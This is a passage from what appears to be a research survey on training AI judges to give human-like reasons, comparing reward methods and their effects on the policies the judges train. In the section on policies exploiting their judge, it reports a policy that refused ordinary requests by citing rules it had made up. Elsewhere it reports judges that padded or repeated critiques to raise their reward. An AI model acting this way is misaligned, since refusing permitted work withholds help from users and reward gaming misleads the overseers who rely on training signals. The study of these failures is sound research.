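Average accuracy also hides which pairs a judge gets wrong. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show why this matters for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy favours the better answer over the worse one than its reference version does, on a logarithmic scale. The loss is $\ell_+=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $\ell_-=-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it doesn't, where $\beta$ is a constant. The two gradients differ by

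$$\nabla\ell_- - \nabla\ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

Two judges that are each wrong on 20% of pairs can have different effects on the policy they train. If one judge's errors are scattered and the other's all favour responses with confident headings, the policy can learn from the second judge to use confident headings.

### Two judges with nearly equal accuracy

Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, the largest judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, with Qwen3-14B, a general model they hadn't trained as a judge. The two models' label accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on HelpSteer3 (74.7% against 74.1%), RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference. But on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's rationales missed the decisive reasons in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

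Each judge then trained a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average score on outside benchmarks kept improving, but with RRM-32B it collapsed. Lai and colleagues think the second policy learned to exploit superficial cues that RRM-32B rewarded.

This is good evidence that label accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a judge is. It is weaker evidence about rationales, because the judges also differ in size and training history, and Qwen3-14B comes from the same model family as the policy. Each judge had only one run, so the collapse could also have been partly due to chance.

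### Supervising the reasons

In their other comparisons, which are closer to an experiment, Lai and colleagues trained judges from the same starting models with and without requiring the rationale to match a reference. They then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B. The table gives the resulting policies' average scores on all eight benchmarks, on the five whose answers a key or program can check, and on the three in which language models grade open-ended conversation.

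| Judge used to train the policy | All eight | Checkable | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, untrained | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, verdict-only | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, verdicts and rationales | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, untrained | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, verdict-only | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, verdicts and rationales | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

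Rationale supervision beat verdict-only training by a little over two points at both sizes. The gain was larger in conversation but also appeared on the five checkable benchmarks. No judge improved the policy's average on those benchmarks, but the average fell less when the rationales were supervised.

Supervising the judge's rationales didn't help everywhere. At 8B, the policy trained with the rationale-supervised judge scored 26.9 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, against 30.3 with the verdict-only judge and 35.0 with the untrained one. It also scored lower than the verdict-only judge's policy on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations (51.7 against 55.0). At 14B, it was slightly behind on the programming test LiveCodeBench (49.4 against 50.1) and level on IFBench.

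The 8B comparison is more informative than the 14B one because the 8B judges' label accuracy differed by less than one point on all three preference tests. At 14B, the rationale-supervised judge was also about four points more accurate on RewardBench 2, so better verdicts could explain its better policy.

The effects of verdict-only training fit the theory less well. At 14B, this training made the judge's rationales clearly worse on all three tests, but the resulting policy was 0.3 points better than the one from the untrained judge. At 8B, the rationales hardly changed, but the policy was 0.5 points worse. These differences are small and may be noise. Still, if poor rationales reliably harmed policies, we would expect some harm at 14B.

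Wang and colleagues, who found that their measure of rationale consistency fell under verdict-only training, also used their judges to train policies. They started from a lightly fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested the trained policies on Arena Hard v2, where a language model compares each answer with a baseline.

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.6% | 41.1% |
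| Trained with the verdict-only judge | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Trained with the rationale-supervised judge | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The confidence intervals for the two judges overlap on hard prompts (17.5–20.9% and 19.6–23.4%) but not on creative writing prompts (60.3–63.6% and 67.5–71.0%). Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts contain requirements, such as word limits, that a policy can more easily ignore without penalty when the judge was trained on verdicts alone.

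However, their rationale-supervised judge was also more accurate, at 87.1% against 84.9% on RM-Bench and 82.0% against 75.7% on JudgeBench, so even someone who thinks that only verdicts matter would have predicted that it would produce a better policy. The result does support the practical claim that supervising a judge's reasons during training can improve its verdicts.

Li and colleagues compared several training methods with the same 12-billion-parameter starting judge and a 4-billion-parameter policy. The first column of figures shows the judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks, and the other columns show the policy's scores.

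| Judge's training | Judge accuracy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Verdict-only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

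Here, judges trained with the two earlier methods of supervising rationales produced policies about as good as those from verdict-only judges. Wang and colleagues' method needs human critiques, so it was at a disadvantage because it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. Li and colleagues' own method produced a better policy on all three tests, but its judge was again more accurate. We would know more about the role of the critiques if they had also trained a policy with the version of their judge that lacked only the reward for critique content.

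### How much do the correlations show?

Lai and colleagues correlated their judges' test scores with the average performance of the resulting policies. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 for label accuracy and 0.947 for the fidelity score, which requires a correct verdict and the decisive reasons. The other two test sets gave similar results. These correlations are based on seven judges: RRM-32B and three versions of each of the two Qwen3 models.

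The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy, very poor fidelity and the worst policy. Recalculating from the paper's scores without it gives a different picture:

| Test set | Label accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, seven judges | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
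| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is still the better predictor on every test set, but label accuracy is no longer a poor one. All these figures are imprecise because there are only seven judges. Even if the judges were independent, a correlation of 0.366 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.9.

The paper's table of policy scores leaves out RRM-32B, but the reported correlations imply an average of about 54.8 for its policy, a point above the score before training. Either the policy collapsed from a higher peak, or the correlations use a score from before the worst of the collapse.

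The correlation is also somewhat circular. Two of the seven judges learned to match reference rationales from Gemini 3 Pro, and the fidelity score measures agreement with references from the same model, so those two were bound to score well. They also trained the two best policies, which means the correlation partly repeats the earlier finding that this training method worked.

### Policies that exploit their judge

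In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the Liu team that trained DeepSeek-GRM) tested directly whether policies exploit the judges used to train them. They used gpt-oss-120b, a capable open-weight model, as a "gold" judge in place of human annotators. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to output only a number. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's thinking traces, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores more the closer they were to the gold score. The researchers then used each judge to train policies for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

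With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received almost the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented it.

Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters only seemed to solve the problem. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, but one highly rated policy was exploiting the gold judge too. It refused ordinary requests by citing rules it had made up, and added text presenting the refusal as correct. All of the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected used this strategy, and the gold judge kept rewarding it even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against the strategy. On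 the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy beat the baseline about 90% of the time.

Nothing suggests that the policies in the earlier tables behaved this way, but a high score on Arena Hard v2 can't rule it out. That is a reason to give more weight to the checkable benchmarks, where rationale supervision gave smaller gains.

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the imitation stage, which is the closest match in their study to training on verdicts alone. At 4 billion parameters, the resulting judge's agreement with the gold judge was 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, against 85.9 for the judge that had imitated the gold traces. Yet policies trained with it ended with low gold scores, much like those trained with non-reasoning judges. They conclude that supervising the reasoning process can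 be critical.

The result again shows that agreement on a fixed test reveals little, but it doesn't clearly show that better reasons help. The study didn't measure whether either judge's reasons were sound, and the policy it examined from the imitating judge was good only by the gold judge's ratings. The smaller judge may have copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning.

Raychev and colleagues found nearly the opposite for judges that give no reasons. Their policies wrote stories, and their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes to give verdicts without reasoning. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, some by GRPO with a thinking trace and others by fine-tuning to output only the verdict. The thinking judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only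 judge reached a higher peak rating. The average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two thirds of direct comparisons.

More training could make a thinking judge less useful. In one experiment, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of it with 82.3% accuracy. In another run, the policy's rating from its own thinking judge kept rising between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Raychev and colleagues suggest that GRPO may teach a judge reasoning that supports the right labels on familiar stories but becomes unreliable on the policy's new ones. They haven't tested this hypothesis.

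Their gold judge may also have favoured policies from judges that, like itself, gave verdicts without reasoning. When a different model compared stories from two of the matched settings, it preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. Highly rated policies could also be repetitive, and in one setting 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's policy began with the same line.

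The two studies' results differ for non-reasoning judges but are fairly consistent for reasoning judges trained only on their final judgments. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, these reasoning judges led to exploitation. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with these judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges.

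### What caused the better policies?

A judge's rationales can affect the policy only through its verdicts, so training a judge to give better reasons can help the policy only if it also improves the judge's verdicts on the policy's answers. Lai and colleagues' 8B comparison is the best evidence that it does, since the judges were almost equally accurate on familiar pairs and the policies still differed. But this is one comparison with one run per judge, and the better policy lost ground on two benchmarks.

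Training on rationales also gives a judge more information. A label identifies only the better answer, while a reference rationale may point out a wrong date, a missing section or a broken word limit. The judge could learn from these details and become more accurate on new answers without relying on the reasoning it writes, so policy results can't show that its verdicts depend on that reasoning.

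The missing measurement is how accurately each judge grades the policy's own answers at several points in training, compared with labels from people or from a check the policy can't influence. If the rationale-supervised judge stayed accurate for longer, that would explain its advantage. Repeating the measurement with its reasoning removed would then show whether it needed the reasoning to stay accurate. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct how often their judges agreed with the gold judge during training, but they couldn't trust the result because their records didn't identify individual answers well enough.

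## Can a judge be trained to give the reasons that people give?

Four methods from 2026 reward a judge both for reaching the right verdict and for giving reasons that match a reference. All four produced judges whose reasons were closer to the references than those of judges trained on verdicts alone. Verdicts mostly became more accurate too, by up to nine points, although another team retested two of the methods and found almost no gain. It is harder to tell whether these judges reason better or have learned which remarks annotators tend to make.

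### One group of judgments under three rewards

Suppose a judge writes eight judgments of one pair. Two reach the right verdict for sound reasons, three reach it for unsound reasons, and three reach the wrong verdict. The table shows the score for each kind of judgment under three rewards, with the resulting GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Judgment | How many | Verdict-only | Bonus of 0.5 for sound reasons | All-or-nothing |
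|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound reasons | 2 | 1 (+0.77) | 1.5 (+1.22) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Right verdict, unsound reasons | 3 | 1 (+0.77) | 1 (+0.41) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Wrong verdict | 3 | 0 (−1.29) | 0 (−1.22) | 0 (−0.58) |

With the bonus, for example, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so a sound judgment gets $(1.5-0.75)/0.61=1.22$. Verdict-only training treats sound and unsound right verdicts alike, while the bonus strengthens the sound ones three times as much as the unsound ones. The all-or-nothing reward weakens the unsound ones exactly as much as it weakens wrong verdicts.

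No program can measure soundness directly, so the four methods check whether the reasons match a reference. A judge with true but unusual reasons therefore falls in the middle row. In the Apollo 11 example, that row would include both a judge that picks A because A keeps to the question and one that picks A because of an error it made up. The bonus still makes the unusual judgment somewhat more probable, but the all-or-nothing reward makes it less probable and treats it the same as a wrong verdict.

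The bonus has this mild an effect only when some of the verdicts in the group are wrong. If all eight verdicts are right and the reasons in four judgments match the reference, the rewards are 1.5 and 1, and the advantages are +1 and −1. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On pairs that a judge finds easy, even a small bonus therefore strongly discourages unusual reasons. If no judgment's reasons match the reference, the bonus scheme reduces to verdict-only training. Under all-or-nothing, every judgment in that group earns zero, so the judge doesn't learn even which answer was better.

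A bonus for matching people's reasons can also lead a judge to give up some accuracy in its verdicts to match more often. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs and earns the bonus on 40% has an expected reward of 1.00, but one that is right on 78% and earns the bonus on 60% has an expected reward of 1.08. Li and colleagues acknowledge that maximising their own reward isn't the same as maximising accuracy, even though a right judgment always earns more than a wrong one.

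### What counts as a match

None of the four methods gives credit for the reasons behind a wrong verdict. They differ in how they score the reasons when the verdict is right.

Wang and colleagues call their method RM-NLHF, after the title *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. GPT-5 mini picks out the key arguments in the human critique $h$ and the judge's critique $c$, meaning arguments strong enough to justify the choice on their own, and counts how many the two share. Precision is that number as a fraction of the judge's arguments, recall is the same number as a fraction of the annotators', and $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of the two. The reward is

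$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is invalid,}\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat l\neq l,\\ 1+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[F_1(h,c)>0.5] & \text{if } \hat l=l,\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. If the human critique names a fatal error, that error is the only human argument that counts. Suppose the annotators regard B's mistake about Collins as fatal. A judge that names it along with one other key argument has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so $F_1$ is 0.67 and the judge earns the bonus. With two other key arguments, precision falls to 1/3 and $F_1$ to exactly 0.5, which isn't enough. The judge loses the bonus for its extra arguments, even if they are true.

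The second method comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by the team that introduced rationale consistency. (They are also Wang and colleagues, but a different group.) Their method reuses that measure's one-to-one matching between the judge's ordered reasons and the human list $H$. The reward is the average precision of the judge's list, multiplied by 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

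$$R=\mathbf{1}[\hat l=l]\cdot\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k}P@k\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{reason } k \text{ has a match}]$$

$P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that have a match. In the "Tips" example, o3 recovered three of the annotators' four reasons. A judge that listed those three first would score $(1+1+1)/4=0.75$. If it put two unmatched reasons ahead of them, it would score $(\tfrac13+\tfrac24+\tfrac35)/4=0.36$.

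Because the formula multiplies instead of adding, a right verdict with no matching reason scores zero, as under all-or-nothing scoring, while one with a partial match scores a little above zero. Suppose that in the group of eight, the sound judgments score 0.6 and the unsound ones 0.1. The advantages are +1.70 for the sound judgments, −0.36 for the unsound ones and −0.77 for the wrong verdicts. Training still discourages the unsound judgments, but less than it discourages the wrong verdicts.

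In R-Align, Lai and colleagues use their test for spurious correctness as a reward. The judge gets 1 if its verdict is right and its rationale includes the decisive reasons in the reference, and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues train with PPO, not GRPO, so the advantages in the table only illustrate their reward. They also instruct their meta-judge to reject rationales that invent reasons. The other three rewards have no such rule for false claims on points that the reference doesn't mention.

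Li and colleagues' method, EnGRICH, compares a critique with a short rubric: up to five key points about the two answers that a good critique should make. A verifier model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the three counts, the score is

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

and a right verdict earns $1+0.5\,q$. Suppose the rubric for the Apollo 11 pair has three points: B is wrong about Collins, A answers both parts of the question, and B's passage about the rocket is irrelevant. A critique that states the first, omits the second and praises the rocket passage as essential scores $2/(2+1+2)=0.4$. If it hadn't mentioned the rocket, it would have scored 0.5. So the reward penalises a false statement more than an omission, but only on the points in the rubric. The false remark that B omits Aldrin from the crew would cost nothing unless the rubric had a point about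 the crew.

### Pairs that come with only a label

Few preference datasets include human critiques. RM-NLHF trained on 164,062 pairs, of which 36,255, all from HelpSteer3, had critiques. For the others, the method trains a meta-judge to predict the reward. This meta-judge is a copy of the judge's base model that outputs a single number instead of text. It reads the pair and the critique and estimates the reward $R$ that GPT-5 mini's comparison would have produced. When the verdict on a pair without a human critique is right, the judge earns

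$$R'=1+\max(0,\,M-1)$$

where $M$ is the meta-judge's estimate. A wrong verdict earns 0 as before.

The judge's critiques change as it learns, so a meta-judge trained only at the start has to grade critiques unlike those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues found that the meta-judge's accuracy declined during training. In the version they recommend, each training step first updates the meta-judge on the judge's newest critiques of pairs that have human critiques, then uses it to grade the judge's critiques of the other pairs.

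They tested this in smaller experiments, using the human critiques for only half of HelpSteer3. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests.

| Reward on the half without critiques | Judge based on Qwen, 7B | Judge based on Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Meta-judge trained once | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Meta-judge updated throughout | 55.5% | 63.6% |

Most of the gain came from having a meta-judge at all, and updating it added less than one point. Wang and colleagues also report that the mixture in the first row did worse than verdict-only training on both halves, which they attribute to conflicting rewards. GRPO compares each judgment only with others of the same pair, so larger rewards on one half can't simply outweigh those on the other. The conflict is more likely that the rewards discourage vague critiques on only half of the pairs.

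EnGRICH uses 12,000 pairs with human critiques, also from HelpSteer3, and 48,000 with only labels. Before training, the proprietary model Qwen3.7-Max turns the human critiques into reference rubrics. A rubric generator then learns to write similar rubrics from only the prompt and the two answers, so it can write one for any pair.

The generator keeps learning while the judge trains. For each pair it writes several rubrics, and the verifier scores the judge's eight critiques against each one. A rubric earns more if its scores $q$ put the critiques in the right order:

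$$r=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\log\sigma(q_i-q_j)$$

$\mathcal P$ is the set of all critique pairs $(i, j)$ in which critique $i$ should score higher than critique $j$. On the 12,000 pairs, critiques with right verdicts should score higher than those with wrong ones, and the reference rubric determines the order among critiques with equally good verdicts. On the 48,000 pairs, only the rule about right and wrong verdicts applies.

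Li and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time. These are the average accuracies of the Gemma3-12B judge on seven tests, calculated from their results:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% |
| No second attempt when all eight verdicts are wrong | 69.3% |
| No reward for critique content | 68.2% |
| Critique supervision only on the 12,000 pairs | 67.4% |
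| Rubric generator fixed after its initial training | 66.7% |
| Ordinary verdict-only training | 67.4% |

Supervising critiques on only a fifth of the pairs gave no gain over verdict-only training. This fits the finding about RM-NLHF's mixture, though here the mixture did no harm. More surprisingly, the version with a fixed rubric generator did slightly worse than verdict-only training, even though its rubrics came from human critiques. The full method's advantage therefore depends on the continued updates, which on four fifths of the data use only the preference labels.

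That complicates the claim that the judge learns human criteria. On a pair with only a label, a rubric is rewarded more for points that appear in critiques with the right verdict, whether or not those points are what makes the answer better. If annotators favour long answers, the point "Response B gives more detail" could be rewarded. The ranking on the 12,000 pairs works against this, and GPT-5.5 judged samples of the rubrics to be better after the continued training. The human critiques also contribute something that labels don't. When Li and colleagues varied the number of critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels, both accuracy and critique quality rose with the number.

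### How judges exploit these rewards

A judge can also exploit a reward for matching people's reasons. At first, Wang and colleagues rewarded RM-NLHF's judge only for recall, the share of the human arguments it recovered. The judge learned to write a great many critical remarks, and its training reward rose while its accuracy on benchmarks fell. If the annotators made two arguments and a judge makes ten that include both, its recall is perfect but its precision is only 0.2. Its $F_1$ is 0.33, which is too low for a bonus.

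$F_1$ didn't end the problem, because in longer runs the judge began to repeat the same critique. Its answers became too long and its verdicts got worse, while its reward for critique content kept rising. GPT-5 mini and the learned meta-judge had apparently been giving credit for the repeats. Wang and colleagues then told the comparing model to check for repetition first, and a critique that repeats a point now scores zero.

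The average-precision reward has a similar weakness in theory. Reasons listed after the last match don't lower it, and the judge can list any number of reasons during training, so adding guesses at the end can only help. The paper doesn't report that this happened. Long lists can't explain the judge's higher rationale consistency, because every judge gives the same number of reasons in that test.

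The same team also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the resulting judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Nothing in that reward ties the verdict to the reasons, so a judge can correctly list the faults of answer A and then choose A. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the correctness of the verdict fixed this. But the combined reward only requires both to be right, so a judge could still learn to produce good reasons and correct verdicts separately, without basing one on the other.

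RM-NLHF's results give less clear support for withholding credit when the verdict is wrong. The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% accuracy with that rule and 62.8% without it. Stronger evidence is that, without the rule, the critiques' similarity to the human ones stopped improving, or even declined, in the later stages of training.

### How much the verdicts improve

Each team compared its method against verdict-only training of the same starting model. The tests differ between methods, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

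| Method and judge | Test | Verdict-only | With supervised reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, 7B | average of seven | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Average precision, 14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Average precision, 14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| R-Align, 8B | RewardBench 2 | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| R-Align, 14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| R-Align, 14B | PPE-Preference | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| EnGRICH, 4B | average of seven | 65.9% | 69.2% |

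The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8% for its 7-billion-parameter judge, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain is about two points, not three. Its 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.0%, against 70.4% for the version of RM-R1 that started from the same model. That comparison is weaker because the two judges also had different training data.

The average-precision reward produced the largest gain in the table, nine points on JudgeBench. The larger, 30-billion-parameter judge from the same paper gained six points there. The most dramatic single result is a rise from 76% to 95% on JudgeBench's programming questions, but there are only 42 of them. The 14-billion-parameter judge's improvement on knowledge questions, from 56% to 67%, is stronger evidence because it was measured on 154 pairs.

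Li and colleagues reimplemented both of the earlier methods that use human critiques. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, average accuracy on seven tests was 65.9% after verdict-only training, 65.9% with the average-precision reward and 66.3% with RM-NLHF. The two older methods did no better with Gemma3-12B. Differences in training conditions may partly explain these results. The average-precision reward was limited to pairs with critiques, and it matched verdict-only training on Qwen with a fifth of the data. RM-NLHF's own experiments used nearly three times as many pairs as Li and colleagues did, and trained judges that write long thinking traces, which Li and colleagues' judges don't. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. This could also affect EnGRICH's lead of about three points, so the size of any of these gains is uncertain until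 a team with no method of its own compares them.

### What the supervision costs

These judges don't need a meta-judge, verifier or rubric after training, so they take no more resources to run than other judges. The extra work is in training, which requires references and a check of every critique.

| Method | Source of the references | Model that checks the match during training |
|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | human critiques for 22% of pairs | GPT-5 mini; a learned meta-judge for the other pairs |
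| Average precision | human critiques for all pairs | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| R-Align | Gemini 3 Pro for all pairs, using human comments on HelpSteer3 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| EnGRICH | human critiques for 20% of pairs, converted by Qwen3.7-Max | a verifier built on the judge's own base model |

RM-NLHF's extra checks lengthened each training step from 156 to 196 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter judge and from 655 to 766 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter judge. Over 1,200 steps, this adds about 13 and 37 hours, respectively, on 32 processors. These times are for a system that checks finished critiques while the judge is still writing others. Without this overlap, a step for the smaller judge takes 289 seconds.

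Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini for the checks partly because it cost less than a seventh as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini's comparison with the main human arguments agreed with the labels 86% of the time, while Gemini's agreed 92% of the time. One bonus decision in seven may therefore be wrong, although the true rate could be quite different because the sample was so small.

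R-Align needs the fewest human critiques but depends most on a proprietary model, since Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference for every training pair. Having Gemini also grade every critique during training would have cost too much, so Lai and colleagues looked for an open-weight model to do the grading. GPT-OSS-120B matched Gemini's grades most closely, with F1 scores of 84 to 91 on the three test sets. Training can still be affected by any mistakes in Gemini's references, and also by the cases where GPT-OSS-120B grades a critique differently from Gemini.

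EnGRICH calls no outside model once training has begun, but its verifier may make more than 30 comparisons for each pair, with up to four rubrics and eight critiques to check. Li and colleagues report a total overhead similar to that of the two older methods.

The human critiques these methods train on all come from one dataset, HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues warn that its critiques may not reflect the preferences of people in other regions or cultures. A learned meta-judge or rubric generator would apply one group of annotators' habits to several times as much data as those annotators saw.

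### Better reasoning or better-matched lists?

The best evidence that judges learned more than a way of writing comes from tests with checkable answers. JudgeBench pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and scores only the verdict, so writing in the annotators' style wouldn't by itself raise a judge's accuracy there by nine points. RM-NLHF provides similar evidence from programming. Its judge chose what it considered the best of eight programs for each of 164 problems, and 86% of its choices passed all the tests. For the verdict-only judge, the figure was 75%, slightly below the 77% that the model writing the programs achieved without any selection. The gap between the two judges is hard to explain unless the first had become better at recognising working code.

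R-Align's results on PPE-Preference suggest the opposite. Supervising the 14-billion-parameter judge's rationales cut spurious correctness from 45.7% to 26.9%, but accuracy stayed at 65.7%. The judge's reasons became much more like Gemini's, while its verdicts matched the human votes no more often. Gemini had written the test references by explaining labels, and it had also written the training references. The judge may therefore have learned how Gemini explains a preference without learning anything about what people prefer. On RewardBench 2, spurious correctness fell from 29.0% to 14.6%, but accuracy also rose by four points. That benchmark includes factual and mathematical questions, where a better explanation is more likely to involve finding a real error.

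The average-precision method has a similar limit. It raised the judge's rationale consistency by a large amount on HelpSteer3-Atomic but by only about one point in creative writing, where other annotators had supplied the reasons. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the kind of data and annotators in the training set. The method also prevented the drop in consistency that verdict-only training caused in creative writing, which may be the more useful result.

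Some changes in the critiques also follow almost automatically from the references. After training with the average-precision reward, one-sided praise made up 0.05% of the judge's reasons, compared with 62% after verdict-only training. But the human lists consist almost entirely of faults, so praise could rarely earn a reward. A judge would learn to stop praising even if it understood the answers no better. Likewise, RM-NLHF's judge used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often than the verdict-only judge, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Its critiques also contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, against 1,633. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of more specific criticism, but it could also partly reflect the vocabulary of the HelpSteer3 annotators.

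A fairer test would measure something that the reward didn't. Researchers could count the false statements in a judge's critiques before and after training, including those on points the reference doesn't mention. They could also score the critiques against reasons from annotators who had no part in the training data, as the creative-writing test does. If a judge made fewer false statements, gave more of the new annotators' reasons and reached better verdicts, researchers could reasonably say that its reasoning had improved. A higher match with the original references wouldn't be enough, because a judge could list every fault the annotators found and still add a false one.

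## Can rationales be checked without a reference explanation?

Rationales can be partly checked without a reference explanation. A checker can compare a judge's claims with the two answers and test whether the claims support the verdict, without knowing what annotators wrote. Training with such checks has produced judges that draw fewer unsupported conclusions and proof-checking models that report fewer nonexistent errors. But the checker is usually another language model, which also makes mistakes, and none of these checks shows that the stated reasons caused the verdict.

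### Three scores for one rationale

Sun and colleagues' method, DeCert, gives a rationale three scores from 0 to 1: soundness (whether the claims are true and the inferences hold), coverage (whether the rationale deals with the important issues) and decision support (whether the verdict follows).

To score soundness, a language model checks each claim against the prompt and the answers. A conclusion can't score higher than the observations behind it, and each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, gets the score of its weakest claim. In the Apollo 11 example, the invented claim that B omits Aldrin would lower the score for correctness, even if the judge also noticed the real error about Collins.

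To measure coverage, GPT-4o-mini reads the prompt and both answers, but none of the judgments, and lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison, each with an importance from 1 to 3. A second prompt is then used to match each issue to at most one of the judge's claims. Each issue gets full, half or no credit, and an unsound claim earns less.

Decision support starts from a fixed weight $\omega_k$ for each criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. Write $d_k=+1$ if the rationale establishes that A wins criterion $k$, $-1$ if B wins it and 0 for a tie. If the rationale leaves a criterion open, the formula assumes the value that is worst for the verdict. With $v=+1$ for a verdict for A and $-1$ for B,

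$$M=\min_{d}\;v\sum_k\omega_k d_k,\qquad S_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1+M}{2}$$

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for clarity, and the judge has to compare the two answers about Apollo 11.

| What the rationale establishes | Verdict | $M$ | $S_{\text{dec}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is more correct | A | 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 | 0.50 |
| A is more correct, B more complete | A | 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 | 0.50 |
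| A is more correct, B more complete, clarity equal | A | 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.60 |
| A is more correct, B more complete, clarity equal | B | −0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = −0.2 | 0.40 |

The judge loses nothing by saying that B is more complete, because not mentioning completeness counts just as much against A. But it gains by saying that the answers are equally clear.

The fixed weights can also give odd results. For code, Sun and colleagues use 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If B's program crashes but B wins the other three criteria, a verdict for A scores 0.40 and a verdict for B scores 0.60. Most programmers would choose A, but a weighted sum cannot represent a fatal fault.

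The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores for soundness, coverage and decision support, $(S_{\text{snd}}S_{\text{cov}}S_{\text{dec}})^{1/3}$, so a rationale that fails badly on one can't make up for it on the others. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how many hours light takes to travel $7.15\times10^{12}$ metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours, while Answer B makes a unit conversion error and gives about five minutes. Two judgments choose A. One identifies the conversion error and scores 0.98 overall. The other describes B's five minutes as "factually correct" and bases its choice mainly on A's presentation and standard rounding of the speed of light. It scores 0.49 overall, with 0.23 for soundness and 0.50 for coverage. Both score 1.00 for decision support.

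A rationale can support its verdict just as well when the verdict is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues collected human preferences and reasons for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and tested twelve judges on them. The judges could write rationales that supported their own verdicts even when people had preferred the other answer.

### Learning from equally correct verdicts

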